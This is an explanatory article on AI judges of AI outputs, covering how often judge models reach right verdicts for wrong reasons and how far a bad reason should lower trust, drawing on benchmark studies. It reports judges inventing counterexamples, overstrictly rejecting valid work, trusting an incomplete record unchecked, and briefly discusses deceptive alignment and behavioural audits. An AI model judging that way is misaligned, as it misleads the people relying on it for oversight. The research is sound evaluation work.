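# When AI Judges of AI Outputs Give Confident Reasons That Are Wrong

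## What an AI judge produces: a verdict, reasons and a confidence

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses the output of another model, such as an essay, a proof or a piece of code. Researchers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and it spread because it scales better than human assessment. The judge returns a verdict and usually gives reasons for it, called the rationale. Many systems also collect a confidence, an estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. A judge that assesses whether an output is correct, as with a proof, is usually called a verifier.

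A verdict can be right while the reasons for it are poor. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sets of advertisements. A user wanted ads for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three labelled options under a heading that described them as under 100 characters. Human experts preferred B. They commented that A never names the product, uses hashtags, which don't suit ads, and breaks the limit. They also criticized B for leaving out the "play in advance" idea.

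Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, judged the same pair. Each had to list its reasons before choosing. Both chose B, so they score the same on verdicts alone, but their reasons differed. o3 listed A's breach of the limit, the missing product name and, as a point against B, the dropped "in advance" wording. These were three of the experts' four points. o3-mini wrote that B presents its ads as under 100 characters while A doesn't mention the count, that B's emojis add appeal, and that B labels its options clearly. None of these reasons was on the experts' list.

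o3-mini's reasons are not exactly false, though. B does carry that heading and does label its options. The trouble is that the heading is B's own claim about itself, and o3-mini gave no sign of having checked it. The experts' list is open to argument too. The user never specified 100 of what. With the hashtags, three of A's four slogans run past 100 characters; without them, none does; and if the user meant words, both responses pass easily. So a mismatch with the experts is evidence of a bad reason and no more than that. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of human preferences with written reasons in seven languages, make the same concession about their own data: people leave out valid justifications.

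### Verdicts and their uses

The simplest verdict is accept or reject. A judge can also give a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt for this, with instructions to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, as with the ads, the judge picks the better of two outputs, sometimes with the option of a tie. Judges that work from a rubric, a list of criteria, return a verdict and an explanation for each criterion, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

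A judge's verdict can depend on which of these forms it is asked to use. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score two answers separately and then compare them directly, and the answer with the higher score often lost the comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing the requested output format can shift the judgment even when the model and the content stay the same.

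Benchmarks commonly use AI judges. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests models on research-level theorems in computer science and accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 votes are in favor. One of the paper's authors checked ten accepted proofs by hand and found them all correct, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. A judge can also choose among several attempts at one task. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash picked from five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in a set of command-line problems. This raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

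A judge can act as a reward model, with its verdicts serving as the reward signal for training another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this for tasks whose answers no program can check. In that study, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same computing resources. Other judges act while a system is running. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes one that decides at each step whether the system may continue.

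Developers also use judges to decide whether a new model is fit for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an automated behavioral audit among its pre-release evaluations. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's notes on the method, an investigator model tests the new model in simulated scenarios and a separate judge model scores the new model's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions.

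In other systems, a person reads the judgment. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, which a human reviews. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a judge at the jobs company Indeed that checks machine-written statements about candidates against the source documents. For example, it checks whether a résumé supports a claim of five years' Python experience. The paper proposes sending the judge's doubtful verdicts to human reviewers.

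### Where the reasons and the confidence come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on everything before it. Written reasons can therefore shape the verdict only if they come first, although the same internal computation may produce both when the reasons come second. Wang and colleagues put the rationale first, as do Mikhailov and colleagues, while Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked for a yes or no and then an explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter version of reasons-first, in which the judge writes notes that cite the source, the system locks them, and the judge must then score from the locked notes alone.

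The evidence is mixed on whether a judge that reasons first judges better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, and found them about ten percentage points more accurate with it on. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges and found much smaller effects. Asking for rationales lowered the average agreement score by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale when a judge handled each criterion in a separate call, but raised it by 1.4 points when the judge handled all the criteria in one call. Most of that gain came from three weak judges that had often failed to return a usable verdict, and six of the other nine got worse. Length may explain part of the difference between the studies. Thinking mode lets a model work through the problem, while the PRIMEAPE rationales averaged between 33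 and 65 tokens, which leaves room for little more than a justification.

The wording of a rationale can show confidence, for example by hedging with "probably" or stating a fault flatly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares such wording with the model's internal confidence. A prompt can also ask for a number. Qi and colleagues tested a confidence field from 0 to 100 in the judge's output. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), the judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5, choosing 5 in most cases and never choosing 1.

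The third source is the token probabilities. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every candidate, so the probability of "yes" at the point of the verdict can serve as a measure of confidence. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) builds on this idea. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models provided none and OpenAI's reasoning models hid them whenever reasoning was on. A developer can instead run the judge several times and count how often the verdict repeats, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) lists as an alternative. With any of these measures, the developer needs to check the judge's calibration by comparing each confidence level with how often the judge is right at that level.

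### Valid, faithful, coherent

People who complain that a judge's reasons are "wrong" can mean quite different things.

A valid reason is true of the judged output and supports the verdict. For example, "A never names the product" is a valid reason for choosing B. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests for this by requiring the rationale to identify a specific, substantive flaw in the losing answer or strength of the winning one. Merely calling one answer "more accurate" fails. In a borderline example from Jin and Chen, a digit-counting function looped until the number reached 12 instead of 0. The judge correctly rejected the code and quoted the faulty condition, but described the defect as missing logic, while the benchmark labeled it a misused value. The grading counted that as a wrong diagnosis, which seems harsh because a programmer who read the rationale would find the bug at once.

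A reason is faithful if it helped produce the verdict, whether or not the reason is true. Mikhailov and colleagues showed judges each pair of responses in both orders and found that, averaged over judges, the response shown first won both times in 15.0% of decisions. If a judge explained one of these verdicts by saying the winner was clearer, the explanation would be at least partly unfaithful, because the other response won when it was shown first. A judge can also mention a feature without acting on it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges sometimes remarked on an answer's citations and then declared a tie.

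A rationale is coherent if it supports the judge's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tests for this by asking a second model whether the explanation supports the verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. When Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it mostly accepted code that its explanation described as faulty.

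Validity and faithfulness belong to single reasons, coherence to the rationale as a whole. Each can hold without the other two, as these invented judgments of the Tips ads show:

| What the judge does | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses B only because B comes second. It writes that A never names the product, then argues at length that A is better anyway. | The reason about the name is valid. | That reason had no influence, and the rationale points to A. |
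| It misreads B as leaving out the product name and chooses A because of that. It writes this down, then lists graver faults in A. | The reason about the name is faithful. | That reason is false, and the rationale points to B. |
| It chooses B only because B comes second. It writes that A misspells the product name. | The rationale is coherent. | A has no product name to misspell, and the reason had no influence. |

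The properties also differ in how hard they are to check. A reader can check coherence from the judge's text alone. Checking validity also requires the judged output and often some expertise. Checking faithfulness takes more than reading, because someone has to change the input, or look inside the model, and see whether the verdict changes.

Whether a judge's reasons support its verdict is the easiest property to check, but also the least informative about whether the judge is right. Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators rationales without the responses they described and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human preference, annotators still matched 87% of the rationales to the judge's verdict and 2% to the human one.

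### Two kinds of right verdict

A judge is right when it accepts a good output or rejects a bad one, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs it rejects. The counts below follow from the error figures Jin and Chen report for GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with one correct and one buggy program for each task.

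| GPT-4o's task | Correct: accepted | Correct: rejected | Buggy: accepted | Buggy: rejected | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 121 | 43 | 4 | 160 | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 68 | 96 | 0 | 164 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Verdict, then explanation and fix | 44 | 120 | 0 | 164 | 26.8% | 100% |

In the first row, the TPR is 121 out of 164 and the TNR is 160 out of 164. Further down, asking GPT-4o for an explanation after its verdict more than doubled the number of correct programs it rejected. This is odd because the explanation came after the verdict, so its text can't have changed the decision. GPT-4o had to give a reason for each extra rejection, even though the programs were correct and there was no real defect to report.

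Other judges lean toward accepting. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models verify 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already graded. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was more even, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones.

Either rate alone can mislead. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on financial statements, seven of fourteen complete model runs, including GPT-5.5's, flagged every error-free statement as wrong, a TPR of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests a related skill, writing a program that does the checking. GPT-6 Astra's checkers reached a TPR of 78.3% and a TNR of 97.5%. GPT-5.1's reached a TNR of 93.6% but accepted no good solutions, though some of that may come from checkers that returned no usable decision.

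These rates describe a judge's behavior over many outputs. Someone acting on a single verdict can also check the reasons given for it. Suppose a judge rejects a program and lists three faults, and a programmer finds that two of them don't exist. The program may still be broken. The judge may have rejected it because of the third fault, because of a real defect it didn't list, or only because the prompt asked for faults. The programmer still has to decide how far to trust the rejection, given that two of its reasons were wrong.

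## How often a right verdict comes with a wrong reason

The programmer's situation is common, but how common depends on the judge, the task and what counts as a wrong reason. Researchers report their results in different units, but most can be converted into the share of right verdicts that come with wrong reasons. That share ranges from 0% to 100%. Both extremes come from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 on internet standards and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on Indian solar regulations. For stronger models, the share is usually about a quarter or less.

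Researchers need to know the right reason before they can call a judge's reason wrong. They can ask human experts for their reasons and compare the judge's reasons with those, or they can plant a known error in a good answer so that they know the right reason in advance. In a stricter version of the second method, the judge has to pick the cause of each fault from a fixed list, and a program scores its choice. Expert reasons suit open-ended work such as advertisements, where several things matter at once. Planted errors leave less doubt about the right reason, but they may not resemble real mistakes.

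### Comparing the judge's reasons with an expert's

Wang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Tips advertisements, measured this using HelpSteer3, a collection of paired responses for which human experts had written down which response they preferred and why. They drew 250 examples from each of four domains: general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons and dropped generic remarks and repetitions. The researchers kept only the examples with three to seven reasons.

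The judge lists its reasons with the most important first. Another model compares each expert reason *i* with each judge's reason *j* and gives the pair a score *s*<sub>ij</sub> between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that both make the same point on the same evidence. A score of 0 means that the judge missed the point, contradicted it or made it only in general terms. The total for one example is

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

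where π is a way of pairing up the two lists so that no reason on either side appears twice. The formula takes the pairing with the highest total. Without the one-to-one rule, a judge could write one broad complaint ("A ignores the instructions") and get credit for several of the expert's points. The final score, which the paper calls rationale consistency, divides each total by the number of expert reasons |*R*| and averages over all *N* examples:

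$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

On the Tips ads, o3's three matches out of four give it 0.75, and o3-mini scores 0.

Of the 19 models tested, even the best scored only about 0.4. o3-mini and o3 chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower across the whole benchmark, so the result for the ads was not just chance. Gemini 3 Flash trailed Gemini 3 Pro in the same way.

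Wang and colleagues confusingly call this pattern "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that doing so will protect some other goal it has. This experiment provides no evidence about hidden goals, and "right for the wrong reasons" describes o3-mini well enough.

The 0.4 average covers all examples, including those where the judge chose the wrong response. The paper also limits how many reasons a judge may list. With a limit of five, the paper's example, a judge can't score above 5/7, or about 0.71, on an example with seven expert reasons. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons are wrong. The natural benchmark would be how well a second human expert matches the first, which could be well below 1. Comparing models is more informative than looking at the level of the score, since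 all of them face the same lists and the same limit.

Grading proofs is less subjective than grading advertisements. Kong and colleagues call their set of 888 expert-graded proofs VerifierBench, which is unrelated to the test of checking programs with the same name. Their experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation that a small correction would fix. Machine-written proofs often contain a trivial slip early on and a fatal error later, so a judge that stops at the slip and rejects the proof reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

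OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b grades how well each judge's verdict, location of the errors and explanation agree with the expert's notes. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each model rejected (its TNR), the share it rejected with an adequate rationale, and the failure rate calculated from those two shares.

| Judge | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with an adequate rationale | Correct rejections whose rationale failed |
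|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

Across all eleven models, the average fall was 12.3 points, so roughly one correct rejection in five came with a rationale that failed. Incomplete rationales counted as failures along with false ones, so the share of plainly false reasons must be smaller. The proofs were also harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues had removed those on which repeated checks by a model gave the same easy answer and kept plausible ones on which the checks disagreed.

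Claude Opus 4.8 gave the best reasons for its rejections but caught the fewest errors. It rejected few proofs, but when it did, it had usually found the actual fault. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many invalid proofs, but gave poor reasons for a quarter of those rejections. Counting only rejections with adequate reasons, GPT-5.5 still caught 55.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 35.0% for Opus 4.8.

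The stricter grading hardly affected the valid proofs, and GPT-5.5's acceptance rate didn't change at all. This doesn't show that judges give good reasons when they accept, because a valid proof contains no fatal error to locate, and "every step follows" is an adequate explanation even from a judge that skimmed. Wrong reasons for acceptance are therefore much harder to detect this way, and the figures are little help in estimating how common they are.

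### Planting the error in advance

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tests a judge on pairs of answers where the right reason for preferring one is already known. GPT-4o expanded correct answers to questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science and logic into short explanations. For each, it then wrote a flawed counterpart with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed inference, an overclaim or an omission. The judge chose the better answer and briefly explained why. When the choice was right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the judge's explanation named the relevant error or point of comparison.

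On 245 hard items, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this check for 44.4% of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 83.3%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 11% to 78% for Flash and 50% to 100% for Pro. The percentages and interval ends match four good rationales out of nine for Flash and five out of six for Pro, so the samples were probably about that small. With so few verdicts, the gap could easily be due to chance. The paper calls the measure exploratory, and it would be unwise to choose between the two models on this evidence.

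The same results show why a rate calculated only from correct verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini passed the check 75% of the time when its verdict was right, but its verdict was right on only about 27% of the hard items, so it gave a right verdict with a good reason on 20.3% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 76.9%.

Shah and colleagues used the closed list of causes. They planted citations to documents that newer ones had replaced. The judge is given the question, the answer and both documents, and assigns a cause to every fault it reports. If it reports a fault in the content of such an answer, it has correctly flagged a bad answer but given the wrong cause.

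The first test used rules for rooftop solar panels in India. Each answer approved or rejected an application and cited the clauses behind the decision. Qwen 2.5 14B flagged 62% of the answers that relied on a replaced clause, but only 33% when it also had to say that the clause was no longer in force. For Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model from Google, the rate fell from 76% to 24%. Both models nearly always identified the right clause, and their errors were about what was wrong with it.

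The later and more careful test used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Their publisher keeps an exact index of which RFC replaced which, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. The counts below come from runs in which the judge had only the two documents. The solar percentages above are averages over clauses, so they differ slightly from these counts.

| Judge | Documents | Bad answers flagged for any cause | Flagged because the citation was out of date |
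|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Solar rules | 24 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Solar rules | 26 of 42 | 13 of 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Solar rules | 35 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Solar rules | 32 of 42 | 9 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Solar rules | 42 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | RFCs | 31 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | RFCs | 38 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | RFCs | 43 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
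| GPT-5.5 | RFCs | 46 of 48 | 46 of 48 |

Gemma gave the wrong cause for most of its flags on the solar rules, but for none of its flags on the RFCs. The RFC task is simpler because the answer contains one claim, and in 33 of the 48 pairs the old and new documents have nearly the same title. A solar application involves a bill, an installer's proposal, a utility record and several clauses, so a judge has many more things to object to.

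Some of those objections may have been fair. Shah and colleagues treat the solar study as descriptive only, because its answer key failed their own checks. When people reviewed 40 of the supposedly correct answers, they judged only 23 correct. Most of the others cited a wrong clause or left out a second clause that also mattered. The bad answers came from the same template, so a judge that flagged one for a missing rule may have found a real defect that the key didn't list. The falls from 62% to 33% and from 76% to 24% are therefore best read as upper estimates of how often the reasons were wrong.

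### Kinds of wrong reason

The mildest kind of faulty reason is vague or superficial praise, such as calling the winner "more accurate" or liking its emojis. Such reasons are often true, but they would apply just as well to many bad answers. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with university-level proofs. Several AI judges graded more generously than human experts; Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The paper also reports that some judges rewarded persuasive language that lacked sound logic.

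A judge can also find a real but minor flaw and treat it as fatal. Kong and colleagues sorted two models' wrong verdicts by cause. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It objected when proofs skipped steps that mathematicians conventionally omit, used equivalent formulations or made harmless choices of notation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs. It was too strict in 12 of those cases and interpreted something differently from the experts in the other five.

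These counts cover wrong verdicts, but the same fussiness can also produce right ones. A judge that rejects proofs over notation will sometimes reject a proof that also has a fatal error further down. If that happens often, the judges that reject the most valid proofs should also give the most failed rationales when rejecting invalid ones. The judges with the highest and lowest rates of failed rationales fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of valid proofs and gave a failed rationale for rejecting 18.2% of invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8's figures were 3.6% and 2.9%. GPT-5.2 fits less well, at 33.1% and 14.2%, so fussiness is probably only part of the explanation.

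In nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted as a judge, the fatal error was in the reasoning or in the structure of the argument. GPT-5.5 made comparatively few such errors in its own proofs, which suggests that avoiding a mistake and spotting it in someone else's work are partly separate skills.

An invented flaw is worse, because a reader who trusts it will look for something that isn't there. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports invented flaws in a study where weaker models judged the work of stronger ones. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem, another criticized it, and the judge read their exchange. The researchers looked at cases where the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, accepted a solution after the opening statements but rejected it after a full debate, even though both debaters considered it correct. The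 judge tended to make up counterexamples, inputs on which the program would supposedly fail, and its working often contained an arithmetic mistake.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It told the judge to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution. Without these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B judged better in the setups without a critic and about the same in those with one. Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, did worse without them in most setups, partly because more of its replies were badly formatted. So demanding concrete evidence can lead one model to fabricate it but help another judge more accurately.

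Finally, the judge may correctly reject a bad output but name the wrong flaw. Most of the failures on the solar rules look like this, though the caveat about the answer key applies. A judge is more likely to make this mistake when it lacks evidence. In a pilot for the RFC test, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, without the text of either document. It objected to all 24 bad answers but named the right flaw in only 11.

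### Right reasons that the judge hadn't checked

A judge can give the correct reason for a verdict after doing little to establish it. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of 48 replaced RFCs and gave the right cause each time. The researchers then changed the date in the question to before the replacement existed, which made the same answers correct. The model still raised the same kind of objection to 43 of the 48. It was apparently objecting to old documents whatever the date, so its reasons in the first run were right by luck. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false objections to five.

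The stronger judges passed this test, but another one caught them out. In practice a judge of citations often gets an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which. With a correct record, all four judges in the main RFC test flagged 47 or 48 of the 48 bad citations for the right cause, which a simple lookup would also do. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the entries, so that the record showed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges still had both documents in front of them. This is how many of those 24 they caught:

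| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

In nearly all the misses, the judge passed the answer and reported no problem. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of causes, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24, while the other judges rarely or never did. So when the record was complete, "this document has been replaced" was a true reason, but the judges had probably taken it from the record without checking it against the documents.

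Trusting the record isn't necessarily a fault, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete and a person might well trust it too. The record also prevented false alarms. Without it, each judge wrongly flagged six to nine of 48 older RFCs that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With a correct record, three of the four judges flagged none. The warning that restored the catches also brought back most of these false alarms for every judge except Gemma.

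Elasky and colleagues measured checking more directly, by reviewing transcripts with a questionnaire that included whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer's defense of a solution, it had done some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts. When a critic also spoke, that fell to 31%, but the quality of its verdicts hardly changed. It seems to have summarized what the debaters said instead of checking for itself. Three stronger judges kept checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts in full debates. Each figure is based on between 51 and 89 verdicts, so differences of ten points mean little, but a fall of 51 points is far too large to be explained by chance.

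### How reliable the counts are

Rationale consistency measures recall, the share of the expert's reasons that the judge also gave, but not whether the judge's reasons are true. A judge could match three of four expert reasons, add two false ones and still score 0.75. Another could list five true and relevant points that the expert never wrote down and score 0. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3 Plus, the model that matches the reasons, with DeepSeek-R1, the scores barely changed (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on creative-writing examples from different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). These are good signs that the measurement is repeatable, but they don't show how many valid reasons the experts left out, because every version compares the judge's reasons with a human-written list.

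People can agree on a verdict and still disagree about the reasons. In the audit of the solar study, two readers independently reviewed the same 20 cases and agreed on the decision in 80% of them, but on the exact set of clauses behind it in only 15%. Some of the disagreement was trivial, such as writing "4.2" for "4(2)", but often more than one set of clauses supported the same decision. The readers weren't lawyers, and 20 cases is a small sample. Even so, if two people who have the documents match each other's reasons this rarely, an AI judge that doesn't match one expert's list of clauses hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

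Scoring replies by the cause they state is also harder than it sounds. One person labeled 50 replies from the solar study by hand, following the written rule, and agreed with the scoring program on 35, or 70%. The researchers had planned to require 95%. Ten of the 15 disagreements were about whether a reply had named the wrong clause or the wrong cause, neither of which counts as a catch. Only three were about whether a reply was a proper catch or had named the wrong cause. The program is therefore more reliable for counting good reasons than for sorting bad ones into types.

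When a model grades the rationales, its own mistakes affect the count. Kong and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but it had the expert's notes, which made the task much easier than judging the proof. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with one human on 91.7% of 120 rationales. It erred only by being too strict, mostly on answers with a planted omission, so the judges' real scores are probably somewhat higher than the published ones. However, the human could see Sonnet's labels while grading, which may have inflated the agreement.

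The answer key used to score verdicts can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and their automated review flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asks for a program that cleans up file names. Its test supplies three files whose cleaned names are all "txt" and expects three files with that name in the same folder. No real file system allows this, so every correct program fails the test. A judge that rejects a correct program then gets credit for a right verdict, even though there is no valid reason to reject it.

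## How far a wrong reason should lower trust in the verdict

The programmer who finds that two of a judge's three stated faults don't exist could ignore this and go by how often the judge's rejections turn out to be right. They could also refuse to act on the rejection until someone finds a real fault, or take a middle course and treat the rejection as weaker evidence. All three options have serious arguments in their favor, and the choice affects how many bad outputs get through.

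### The case for ignoring the reasons

People rely on barometers, which give no reasons, because the readings have matched the weather. A judge could earn trust in the same way. If 78% of its rejections have turned out to be right, that figure already includes the ones that came with poor reasons. Marking a rejection down for its poor reason then seems to count the same weakness twice. Demanding good reasons also means discarding right verdicts that came with poor explanations.

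There is some evidence that better reasoning doesn't bring better verdicts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students rated how comprehensive its reasoning was on a five-point scale. When the model was given an expert's step-by-step instructions instead of little guidance, its average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45, but the share of correct predictions fell from 82% to 77%.

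This is weak support, however. The comparison covers 22 cases, so the fall in accuracy is a single case. Predicting "violation" every time would also have scored 77%, so the predictions showed very little skill that better reasoning could improve. And the students rated how thorough the reasons were, not whether they were true.

### The case for requiring a sound reason

A stated reason gives other people something to check, answer or repair. Someone told only that their proof is wrong can do none of these. In courts, reasons matter even when the outcome is correct. Raina and colleagues argue that courts in a democracy get their legitimacy from sound reasoning.

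Checking a judge's reasons can also reveal a problem that its track record doesn't show. In the pilot by Shah and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged most of the replaced internet standards, but raised the same objection when a changed date made the answers correct. Its record from the first run would not have revealed the mistake in the second, but anyone who compared its stated reason with the dates would have seen it.

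*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) turns this view into a protocol. A critic model that objects to an answer must supply a "witness", something a verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The objection is valid only if the verifier upholds the witness. An objection without a witness has no effect, even if the answer is wrong.

A rule like this is for deciding when to act on a verdict, so people can follow it without believing that every unsupported rejection is false. They accept missing some bad outputs to avoid rejecting good ones for no reason. That tradeoff may suit a benchmark, where a false objection corrupts the answer key, better than a safety check, where a missed fault could cause harm.

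### The case for treating a bad reason as evidence

A judge that has found the real fault will usually name it. So if the fault it names doesn't exist, it probably didn't find the real one, though it may still have reacted to something wrong with the output.

The philosopher Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways that new information can defeat a reason for a belief. Suppose someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some aren't. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom they trust, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that Herbert's word gave to the claim that some swans aren't white, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may still be right by accident.

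If the fault a judge names doesn't exist, the programmer has less reason to trust the rejection but still needs evidence that the program works, such as a thorough set of passing tests. It's easy to overlook this and conclude that the program is fine because the judge's complaint was wrong.

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) revises Pollock's earlier account so that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument outright can still weaken its conclusion, which fits the middle course well. The paper also suggests an answer to the worry about double counting. The argument from a track record is what Pollock calls a statistical syllogism: this is a rejection by GPT-5.5, most of those are right, so this one is probably right. The argument fails if the case also belongs to a narrower group with a different success rate, such as rejections by GPT-5.5 whose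 stated reason is false. The 78% is an average over rejections with good and bad reasons, so it no longer applies once someone knows which kind they have.

Relying on track records and weighing reasons therefore conflict less than they seem to. Someone who trusts only track records should still want to know how often a judge's verdicts are right when its reasons are wrong, but developers rarely measure this.

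### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much to change one's mind. It is simplest with odds, the chance that an output is bad divided by the chance that it is good. For any new observation *E*,

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid E)}{P(\text{good}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{bad})}{P(E\mid\text{good})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the output is bad than if it is good. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

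This example uses the rates from Kong and colleagues' expert-graded proofs, but the calculation isn't theirs. With 500 valid and 500 invalid proofs, the odds that a proof is invalid start at 1. GPT-5.5 rejects 73.3% of the invalid proofs and 21.1% of the valid ones. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is 73.3/21.1, or about 3.5, so a rejected proof is about 3.5 times as likely to be invalid as valid. The rejection therefore has a 78% chance of being right.

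Now suppose the stated reason fails. GPT-5.5's score on the invalid proofs fell to 55.1% once its rationales counted too. For the moment, read this as the share that it rejects for a good reason. That leaves 18.2% that it rejects for a bad one, about a quarter of its correct rejections. Assume also that every rejection of a valid proof has a bad reason. A bad reason is then a quarter as likely after a correct rejection as after a mistaken one, so the odds fall from 3.5 to about 0.86. The counts are as follows, with halves because they are expected values:

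| GPT-5.5's decision | Invalid proofs | Valid proofs | Share that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects, and the reason holds | 275.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects, and the reason fails | 91 | 105.5 | 46% |
| Accepts | 133.5 | 394.5 | 25% |

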